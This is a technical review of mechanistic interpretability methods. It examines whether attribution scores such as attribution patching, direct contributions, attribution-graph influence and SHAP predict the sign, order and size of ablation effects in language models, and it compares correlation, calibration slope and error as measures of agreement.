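# Do attribution scores predict the size of ablation effects in neural networks?

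## What an attribution score predicts and what an ablation measures

An attribution score estimates how much one part of a neural network contributes to an output. Researchers compute it from runs of the network without changing anything inside. An ablation is the corresponding experiment, in which researchers replace the part with a reference value, run the rest of the network again and measure how much the output changes. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Scores take much less compute than ablations, so researchers rely heavily on them in large models. It therefore matters whether ablating a part with a score of 2 changes the output by about 2.

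### The residual stream and the output metric

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat heads and MLPs as components that read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and write to it by adding a vector. The stream does no processing of its own. After the last layer it is the embedding plus everything the components have added:

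$$h = h_0 + \sum_i v_i$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the vector that component $i$ writes. The network then normalises the stream, which rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called a logit. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

A component here is any part of a network that one can score and ablate, whether a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature. Learned features come from an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. They do this because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and they hope each feature will represent only one.

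The output metric is the single number whose change the score predicts and the ablation measures. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so parts of the network that raise the logits of all names equally don't affect it. This difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a value of 4 means that the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John".

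### The realised effect

To ablate a component, a researcher overwrites its activation (the numbers it outputs on this prompt) and lets every later layer recompute. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's value on another input, and the choice affects the result. Using a value from another input, usually a contrasting one, is called activation patching. In the example, Mary gives the bag in the contrasting prompt, so the right answer becomes "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for activation patching.

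Write $M(a)$ for the output metric when the component has its normal activation $a$, and $M(a')$ for the metric when $a'$ replaces it. The realised effect is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a),$$

the metric with the component replaced minus the metric in the unchanged run. A component that supports the answer therefore has a negative realised effect, because the metric falls when it goes. A component that works against the answer has a positive one. Scores follow the same convention here, and a good score for a helpful component is negative. Published work differs on this point. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, subtract in the same order as here and then take the absolute value; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, subtract the other way round, so that helpful components come out positive.

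*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) points out that ablation shifts the activations away from their usual distribution rather than deleting a component from the computation. Even a perfectly measured $\Delta$ therefore measures the network's response to that shift, which is not quite the same as what the component does.

Realised effects are hard to measure at scale because each component needs its own forward pass (a complete run of the network) on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Ablating each activation separately would take 2.7 billion forward passes, and averaging over a hundred such prompts would take a hundred times as many.

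### Three families of score

The simplest score is the direct contribution. Since the final stream is a sum, and the logits are (apart from the normalisation) a linear function of it, each component's write has its own share of the logit difference. Let $d$ be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". A component that writes $v$ at the last position contributes $v \cdot d$, and replacing $v$ with $v'$ should change the metric by

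$$\hat\Delta_{\text{direct}} = (v' - v) \cdot d.$$

For ablation to zero, this is $-v \cdot d$. The formula omits the final normalisation and, more seriously, everything later components do with the write. In the John and Mary example, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. They write at that position rather than the last one, so their direct contribution is zero, even though later heads use the information. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use direct contributions to rank attention heads, but they write the effect of zeroing a head as $-v \cdot d$ plus a residual. That equation is true by definition, so it predicts the effect only if we also assume that the residual is small.

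Attribution patching takes later components into account. Nanda introduced it in 2023, in a write-up of a project begun at Anthropic, as a fast approximation to activation patching; Kramár and colleagues credit the same underlying expansion to work from 2016 and 2017 too. The method treats the network as a linear function of the activation, at least near the unchanged run:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{grad}} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

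The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the metric changes with each element of the activation. One backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes it for all components at once, and two forward passes compute $a$ and $a'$. Nanda calculates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, making it about 30,000 times faster.

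Both formulas multiply a displacement by a slope. For the direct contribution, the slope is fixed at $d$. For attribution patching, it is the gradient, which includes the routes through later layers. Attribution patching does not account for any change in the slope between $a$ and $a'$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, note that this curvature can change the size of an estimate or even reverse its sign.

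The third family comes from attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a replacement model in which sparse features stand in for the MLPs, and then draw a graph of the features active on one prompt. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation times the linear weight that connects it to the target. To find out how much a feature matters to the output by all routes together, they take the absolute value of every edge, rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and add up the paths of every length. With $A$ as the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node is

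$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Taking absolute values can make influence rank features differently from their ablation effects, as a small invented graph shows. The output receives +3 from feature F and −1 from feature G, and F receives +2 from G and +2 from feature E. After rescaling, the output's incoming edges are 0.75 and 0.25, and F's are 0.5 and 0.5. So F has an influence of 0.75, E has 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and G has 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. If F's activity halves when its input does, removing G raises the output by 1 directly but lowers it by 1.5 through F, for a net change of −0.5. Removing E lowers the output by the full 1.5. Influence therefore ranks G above E, even though removing E changes the output three times as much.

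The graph also holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has by changing where heads attend. It describes the replacement model, which may compute things differently from the original. Influence is a fraction with no sign or unit, so a score of 0.375 must be converted somehow before it can be read as a predicted change in logits.

### Sign, order and size

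A score can support three separate claims: that ablating the component will push the metric up or down (sign), that one component matters more than another (order), and that the metric will move by a stated amount (size). People often infer the next claim from the one before it, but that inference isn't safe. Suppose the logit difference in the unchanged run is 4.0, and three hypothetical heads give these results.

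| Head | Score | Realised effect | Realised effect ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The scores have the right signs and order, but their sizes are far off. The score for head A predicts that ablating it will cut the odds of "Mary" over "John" from 55:1 to less than 3:1, but the odds only fall to about 22:1. The scores of A and B add up to −4.0, which would suggest that these two heads explain the model's entire preference, but their separate ablation effects add up to only −1.3. The ratios in the last column also differ, so no single scaling factor would correct all three scores.

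Some attribution scores fail to predict even the sign of an ablation effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated single features in four pairings of a language model with a sparse autoencoder. Where the ablation had any effect, gradient predictions matched its sign in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, which regresses the output on how active the feature is across natural prompts, matched in only 17–35%. That is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the probe reads only the last token position and predicts no change for a feature that is active elsewhere.

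The ranking of features can likewise fail to predict which ablations have the largest effects. In one example, which Guo and colleagues picked after the main analysis to illustrate this, a model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that ranked first on a statistical importance test barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient gave estimates close to the measured effects of both ablations.

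The worst failure to predict size is in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026). McCann ablated each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and compared the change in loss with the change predicted by attribution patching. The predictions were 10 to 100 times too small. They also failed to put the layers in the right order, with a correlation of only 0.05 between prediction and measurement. This is a harsh test, since the components were whole layers and there were only six data points. It still shows that scores can be wrong by a large factor, and that they can underestimate an effect as well as overestimate it.

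Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that treats the two questions separately. Its "intervention-effect agreement" is a correlation between scores and actual effects, and its "effect-size error" is the average absolute gap between them. The scores for the three invented heads would have very high agreement but also a large error.

### Who relies on size

Many users need the score only to choose which components to test next. Nanda presents attribution patching mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, in which the components with the largest scores are then checked by activation patching. For that purpose, missing a component does more harm than inflating its score, since the check will catch an inflated score. Kramár and colleagues systematically ablate components in descending order of score. Li and colleagues shortlist 192 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M by direct contribution,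 cut the list to 48 by ablating and patching heads one at a time, and search those 48 for a set of at most 12.

When people discard components, the size of the predicted effects matters as well as their order. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use attribution patching to prune the least important connections of a network. The order of the scores is enough to decide which connection goes first, but not to show that the discarded ones are negligible together. If 1,000 discarded components have a score of −0.0001 each, they seem to account for 0.1 of the metric. If their actual effects are ten times larger and simply add up, they account for 1.0, a quarter of the logit difference in the example above.

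Reporting a share of influence also assumes that scores reflect the size of effects. By default, Ameisen and colleagues prune an attribution graph to the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold. That 80% is a share of the scores, and it equals a share of the model's behaviour only to the extent that influence is proportional to actual effects. They treat the graphs as hypotheses to be confirmed by perturbation experiments.

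People rely on attribution scores most when they act on the predicted effect without running the ablation. Shah and colleagues want to choose model edits this way. They give every component a number, predict the output after ablating any subset by adding up the numbers of the remaining components, and pick the subset with the best predicted output. They fitted these numbers by regression on real ablations of random subsets rather than relying on a gradient, using 50,000 ablations for an image classifier with 2,306 components. The fitted numbers predicted new ablations better than a gradient estimate did. However, they measured accuracy by correlation, which doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size, since multiplying every prediction by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

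## Matching the score to the intervention before comparing them

An attribution score predicts the effect of one particular intervention. If researchers compute a score for one intervention and then carry out another, a gap between the two numbers may only mean that they describe different experiments. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) avoids this by deriving both numbers from the same function. Take one prompt, one metric and one component, and let $\delta = a' - a$ be the displacement from the component's normal activation to its value on a contrasting prompt. Let $F(t)$ be the metric after adding $t\delta$ to the activation and letting later layers recompute. The realised effect and the gradient score are then

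$$\Delta = F(1) - F(0), \qquad \hat\Delta_{\text{grad}} = F'(0).$$

These can differ only if $F$ curves between 0 and 1, so any gap is a genuine error in the score.

Agreement can be close under these conditions. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient scores with real patches of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B, using the same trials and the same kind of replacement (a mean). The correlation was 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. But the rank correlation, which compares only the order, was 0.60, perhaps because many heads have tiny effects that are hard to rank.

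A gap between an attribution score and an ablation effect is informative only if both are computed with the same metric, reference value, token positions, patch direction, sign convention, and order of averaging over prompts and taking absolute values.

### The metric, and why gradients fail for KL divergence

The attribution score and the ablation effect must measure changes in the same quantity. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 1 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.73 if the difference was 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if it was already 4. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so an ablation could cut a logit difference from 4 to 0.5 without affecting accuracy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses attribution scores to pick out circuits (small sets of components that carry out a task), then zeroes each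 circuit and records the drop in accuracy. This is a reasonable test of whether a circuit matters, but it can't show whether the scores are the right size.

One popular metric is impossible to predict with an ordinary gradient. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution has moved. If $p$ is the distribution in the unablated run and $q$ is the distribution after the ablation, it is

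$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Now change an activation $a$ slightly. The divergence changes at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{da} = -\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\frac{dq_i}{da}.$$

In the unablated run $q = p$, so every ratio $p_i/q_i$ is 1. The expression then reduces to minus the sum of the changes in the probabilities, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Attribution patching therefore predicts no effect for any component, whatever the true effect is. Syed and colleagues gave a shorter argument for this in 2023: the divergence is never negative and equals zero in the unablated run, so that run is a minimum, where the slope is zero.

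Suppose an ablation moves a two-token distribution from 90:10 to 80:20, which gives a divergence of 0.037. A shift half as large gives 0.011, less than a third as much, because for small shifts the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. The linear estimate is zero in both cases.

Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task-specific metrics instead. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, wanted to measure the divergence itself, and so actually ablated the 100 features with the highest scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a third option, averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, because the slope is generally not zero away from the clean input. The problem also disappears if one patches clean activations into a corrupted run and measures the divergence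 from the clean run, because the gradient is then not taken at the minimum.

### The reference value

Attribution patching predicts the effect of only one replacement value. Researchers can replace a component's value with zero, its mean, or its value on another prompt. They may pick that prompt at random (resample ablation) or construct it to differ from the original only in the information that matters for the task (counterfactual ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fifth option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

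Li and Janson argue that an ablation does damage in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, setting a head to its value on another prompt may push the model towards that prompt's answer, and setting it to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they had in training. Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average, which deletes everything specific to the input with as little spoofing as possible. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and each of those does at least as much damage as the best one.

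They compared these methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task from the John and Mary example. The middle column below gives the optimal-ablation effect as a share of each method's effect, for the median component.

| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
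| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation does about three times as much. A score with the right size for one of these ablations would therefore be badly wrong for another. These ratios are probably larger than they would be for a logit difference, because Li and Janson measure loss relative to the unablated model's own predictions. Like KL divergence, this loss is lowest at the unablated run, so it tends to exaggerate the difference between small and large shifts.

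The right replacement depends on what the researcher wants to remove. Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes, including anything that stays the same across prompts, while patching from a contrasting prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. For example, a head that makes the model predict some name rather than a verb may have the same activation whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". Patching then produces zero displacement, so the head's score and realised effect are both zero, even if zeroing the head would ruin the answer. This probably helps explain why mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). But mean ablation is still a fairly lenient test. If a component is irrelevant, the model should tolerate any value the component takes in the pretraining data,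 and in early results that condition was much harder to satisfy.

Faithfulness estimates can depend on the type of ablation, a point for which *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues. The 2026 paper also gives one example of how much results can change. It ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, to test whether this would identify "backup" heads that take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with mean ablation.

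Li and colleagues selected sets of heads for their influence on how a model responds to symbol counts, then tried eight replacement rules on each set. Under the least favourable rule, ablating the heads removed between 52% and 81% of the response, depending on how the symbols were ordered. No set met their 85% threshold for success under every rule, but every set kept a substantial effect. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations as mean ablations and reached the same conclusions.

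Some attribution scores include a reference value. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) splits each activation into a mean and a deviation from that mean, so mean ablation is the matching test. The study uses zero ablation only as a sensitivity check, and faithfulness varied more under it.

Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, which complicates ablating learned features. If one replaces an activation with a reconstruction that lacks a feature, the output changes because of both the reconstruction error and the missing feature. Guo and colleagues keep the error term, so that an ablation changes only the feature's own contribution.

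### Positions, direction and sign

A component has an activation at every token position, so a score summed over all positions doesn't predict the effect of ablating it at just one. Elimadi first ablated the top 100 IOI features only at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Of these, 98 were inactive there, so removing them did nothing. The features act mostly at the names earlier in the sentence, and Elimadi fixed the problem by ablating them at the task-relevant positions where they were active. Li and colleagues found the reverse pattern because they had selected heads for what those heads write at the last position. Ablating the heads there removed 66–92% of the response to symbol counts, while intervening only at the symbols' positions removed at most 6%.

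The direction of the intervention matters because restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run can have a different effect from removing it from a clean run. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but removing one from a clean run changes nothing because the other still works. If the answer needs both heads, removing one has a large effect and restoring one has none. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* therefore runs separate zero ablations on clean prompts instead of inferring the effect of removal from scores that predict restoration.

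Li and colleagues roughly measured how much the choice of intervention matters. For each symbol ordering, they sampled 500 sets of heads and added up the direct contributions of the heads in each set. These totals had a correlation of 0.84–0.92 with the effect of zeroing the set, but 0.76–0.88 with the effects of patching it in either direction.

Sign errors are easy to make. Comparing a head's contribution of +2 directly with its ablation effect of −2 would make a perfect score look wrong. Taking absolute values avoids this, but it ranks components that hurt the answer alongside components that help it. Elimadi built circuits from the edges (connections between components) with the largest absolute scores and measured them on a scale where 0 is the fully corrupted model and 1 is the clean one. With only the top four edges restored, the circuit scored −0.97, which is worse than restoring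 nothing. Elimadi thinks these edges probably included some with negative effects.

### Averages over prompts

A component can help on one prompt and hurt on another. Suppose two heads have these realised effects.

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −2.0 | +1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Head E looks four times as important as head D if we average over prompts before taking absolute values, but D looks almost five times as important as E if we take absolute values first. Using the first order for the scores and the second for the effects would make D's score look 19 times too small, even if the scores matched the effects perfectly on each prompt.

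Researchers sometimes want opposite effects to cancel. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) discusses prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, where a model may partly favour the more common word. Adding matching prompts that ask which is smaller makes this preference cancel in a signed average and leaves the comparison of sizes. But to measure how much of the behaviour a hypothesis fails to explain, the paper takes absolute values before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

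Ratios have a similar problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as the average metric that a circuit recovers divided by the average for the full model, both measured from a baseline with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and 0.5 above the baseline on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.5. The ratio of the averages is 4.5/4.5, or 100%, because the circuit's errors on the two prompts cancel. The average of the ratios is (75% + 300%)/2, or 187.5%, largely because the full model scores close to the baseline on the second prompt. Dividing realised effects by scores has the same problem when some scores are near zero.

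Gradient scores also require multiplying the gradient by the activation shift on each prompt before averaging. Suppose ablating a feature shifts its activation by −4 on one prompt and by 0 on another where it is inactive, and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.7. The predicted effects are −2.0 and 0, with a mean of −1.0. Multiplying the average shift (−2) by the average gradient (−0.1) gives +0.2, which has the wrong sign. The difference between the two results is the covariance between the shift and the gradient, which can be large for sparse features because they are inactive on most prompts. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17–52% of their estimates, depending on the model, and that including it reversed the sign for 4–26%. Using each prompt's own gradient, rather than an average from similar prompts, halved the prediction error in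 GPT-2 and cut it by about 10% in Gemma-2-9B.

### Gradients against probes for learned features

The main experiment by Guo and colleagues compares a score that describes the intervention with one that doesn't. They used four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with an autoencoder at one layer, and eleven tasks, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. The metric was the log-probability of the answer, in units of its standard deviation within each task. They computed the gradient score by attribution patching, using the exact change to the activation. For the alternative prediction, they multiplied the linear probe's regression slope by the size of the change.

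A probe can mispredict the effect of an intervention even with perfect data. Suppose two features always have the same activation and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first feature has a slope of 1, but changing that feature alone does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions, and two networks could give identical outputs on all of those prompts but respond differently to a change in some other direction. Data from ordinary prompts therefore can't determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect, unless we assume more about the network. This problem applies to their own experiments, where they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, and almost all of the average change they made when steering lay in directions in which the observed activations did not vary.

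The probe's coefficients were far too large. Among features selected by a statistical importance test, the median gradient score was only 2.8–4.6% of the probe's coefficient, so the probe's values were roughly 22–36 times larger. Among features chosen for their large probe coefficients, the coefficients were about 130–400 times the measured effect of steering (adding a small multiple of the feature's direction to the activation).

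Gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly. The predicted sign was right for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and regressing measured effects on predicted ones gave slopes of 0.997–1.000, where 1 means the sizes agree. These steps changed the answer's probability by a median of only 0.02–0.09%, so the result mainly confirms that the scores and interventions were correctly matched. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the features from the importance test. At five times that step, the share rose to 65–74%.

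Full ablations of single features are a harder test than small steps. The results below give the average error in standard deviations of the log-probability.

| Model | Average error: gradient / probe | Correlation with effect: gradient / probe | Sign matched: gradient / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.026 / 0.329 | 0.94 / 0.24 | 92% / 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.097 / 0.216 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 91% / 22% |
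| Gemma-2-9B | 0.082 / 0.196 | 0.57 / −0.05 | 93% / 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.009 / 0.308 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 97% / 35% |

The gradient was better on every model and every measure. In the two Gemma models, however, it predicted signs better than sizes, matching the sign more than 90% of the time with a correlation of only about 0.6. The ablation results don't include a slope, so they don't show whether the gradient tended to overestimate or underestimate the effects. They also don't include the error from predicting no effect for every feature, which would help in judging whether an error of 0.08 is small.

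In the sign results, a prediction of exactly zero counts as a miss. The probe predicted zero for 213 of the 756 combinations of feature and task from the importance test because the feature never fired at the last position, although the gradient predicted an effect. Guo and colleagues almost eliminated these zeros by averaging the probe's input over all positions, but the gradient's prediction was still typically only 6–30% of the size of the probe's.

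### SHAP scores and a change of target

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested scores that differ from the intervention in several ways. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds to different combinations of the others. They used it to explain the predictions of two sentiment probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The inputs were autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small on sentences from film reviews. They then changed features in the language model and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". They chose this mismatch to test whether the scores are informative about the model as well as the probe.

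The scores predicted the size of steering effects only weakly and did not reliably predict their direction. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the steering effects was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the small network. With signs included, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet SHAP and two gradient methods agreed fairly well on the small network, with correlations of 0.42–0.80. Agreement between scores is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Disagreement is more informative. Li and Subramani found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between two methods that start from the same change in activation, so at least one of them must order the components badly.

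Gradients can still work on autoencoder features. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-2, and their gradient predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with ablation effects. The most important difference is probably that they took the gradient of the language model's own output, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed took the gradient of a probe's output.

SHAP and the ablation also use different reference values. For a linear probe with weight $w$, the SHAP score of a feature with activation $x$ is $w(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean over 100 background sentences. The ablation sets the feature to zero. An inactive feature therefore gets a score of $-w\mu$, even though ablating it changes nothing.

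This complicates the comparison of sentence-specific scores with scores averaged over many sentences. For the linear probe, the correlation with the size of ablation effects was 0.41 for sentence-specific scores and −0.27 for averaged scores. Among features active in the sentence, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, respectively, so the apparent advantage of sentence-specific scores came mostly from separating active features from inactive ones. Sentence-specific scores still predicted the direction of the effect better among active features, but their correlation with the signed effect was only 0.14.

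Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create a known change in sentiment. SHAP picked out the features whose activity changed when they appended a clause with clear sentiment (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but not when they deleted the only sentiment word (0.52). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also explain the difference, because they read features at the last token, which falls inside an appended clause but may be far from a deleted word.

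### Checks before plotting scores against effects

- Take the score from the same model and the same metric as the ablation. If the metric is a divergence from the unablated output, don't use a gradient taken at that output.
- Put the ablation's actual replacement value into the score's formula, and sum over exactly the positions that the ablation changes.
- Compute the gradient in the run that will receive the patch.
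- Ablate a feature that is inactive on the prompt. With zero ablation, both the score and the effect should be zero.
- Save signed values for each prompt, then average the scores and the effects in the same way.
- For gradient scores, repeat the intervention with a very small step. The measured effect divided by the predicted one should be close to 1. If it isn't, the likely cause is a mismatch or a bug rather than curvature.

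## Measuring agreement: rank correlation, slope and error

Once a score and an ablation describe the same intervention, each component has a predicted effect and a measured one, and we can summarise how well they agree. Rank correlation, slope and error can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data, as two invented examples show. In both examples, a fall in the logit difference counts as positive, so helpful components have positive scores and effects.

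| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: score | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| A: effect | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| B: score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | | |
| B: effect | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | | |

In example A, the scores rank the components correctly, but the largest score is more than three times the effect it predicts. In example B, the two large scores are within 10% of the effects they predict, but the scores rank the four tiny components in reverse order.

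### Correlations, slopes and errors

Let $s_i$ be the score of component $i$ and $e_i$ its realised effect. Over the $n$ components, these have means $\bar s$ and $\bar e$ and standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(e_i-\bar e)}{n\,\sigma_s\,\sigma_e}.$$

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, whether that line is steep or nearly flat. Calibration, meaning agreement in size, depends on the line itself. Fitting $e = a + bs$ by least squares gives the calibration slope and intercept:

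$$b = r\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_s}, \qquad a = \bar e - b\,\bar s.$$

The sizes agree on average if the slope $b$ is near 1 and the intercept $a$ is near 0. A slope between 0 and 1 means the effects are smaller than the scores predict (attenuation), and a slope above 1 means they are larger (underprediction).

One can also force the line through the origin, since a component with a score of zero should have no effect. The slope is then

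$$b_0 = \frac{\sum_i s_i e_i}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

which is an average of the ratios $e_i/s_i$, each weighted by $s_i^2$. In example A, component 1 has 61% of the weight, so its ratio of 0.3 keeps the slope down at 0.36, even though some small components have ratios of 0.7 or 0.8.

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties and the two ranks of component $i$ differ by $d_i$, it simplifies to

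$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In example B, the ranks of the four tiny components differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so $\rho = 1 - 120/210 = 0.43$. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, is the number of pairs of components that the scores order correctly minus the number they order wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Example B has 9 correct pairs and 6 wrong ones, which gives $\tau = 0.2$.

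The log-log Pearson correlation is the Pearson correlation between $\log|s_i|$ and $\log|e_i|$. It treats a twofold error the same in a large component as in a small one, which suits scores that span several orders of magnitude. However, it ignores signs and can't include zeros, so it leaves out a sparse feature on most prompts, where the feature's effect is exactly zero. The slope on log axes shows how the size of the effect scales with the size of the score. In example A it is 0.76, so doubling the score multiplies the effect by only about 1.7.

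The mean absolute error is the average of $|e_i - s_i|$, in the units of the output metric. Top-$k$ recall is the share of the $k$ components with the largest effects that are also among the $k$ with the largest scores, with both usually ranked by absolute value.

| Statistic | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Pearson | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| Log-log Pearson | 0.98 | 0.88 |
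| Calibration slope (intercept) | 0.32 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.015) |
| Slope through the origin | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.39 | 0.045 |
| Error from predicting zero for everything | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Top-2 recall | 100% | 100% |

All four correlations in example A are at least 0.96, yet the scores predict the effects less accurately than guessing zero for every component. The problem is almost entirely one of scale, since multiplying every score by 0.36 cuts the error from 0.39 to 0.07. The scores in example B need no such correction, but anyone who compared only the Spearman correlations would prefer those in A.

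The mean absolute error should be reported with the error from predicting zero for every component, because inactive components lower the average. If example A also had 1,000 components with scores and effects of zero, its mean absolute error would fall from 0.39 to 0.003, though the scores would be no better. The error from predicting zero would fall by the same factor, so comparing the two would still show the problem with the scores.

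### Why rank correlation is the usual choice

Researchers who prune networks, removing parts to make them smaller and faster, were already using rank correlation a decade ago. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to identify, with little compute, which feature maps (the outputs of single filters) an image classifier could do without. To measure each map's true effect, they removed the 4,224 feature maps in the network VGG-16 one at a time and recorded the absolute change in loss. They estimated this effect with the absolute value of the activation times the gradient, which is essentially attribution patching for zero ablation without the sign.

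They compared this score with several others, including the size of the weights, the average activation and the share of activations that were zero. Most of these are not estimates of a change in loss, so only their order can be compared with the true changes. Spearman's correlation also allows for a relationship that always rises but is not a straight line. They needed the order because pruning removes the least important feature map first.

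Even so, a good ranking of single ablations doesn't guarantee good pruning. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the gradient scores of the pruned parameters with the network's final test accuracy. Removing higher-scoring parameters should lower accuracy, so the correlation should be negative, but the Kendall correlation was 0.046, which is indistinguishable from zero.

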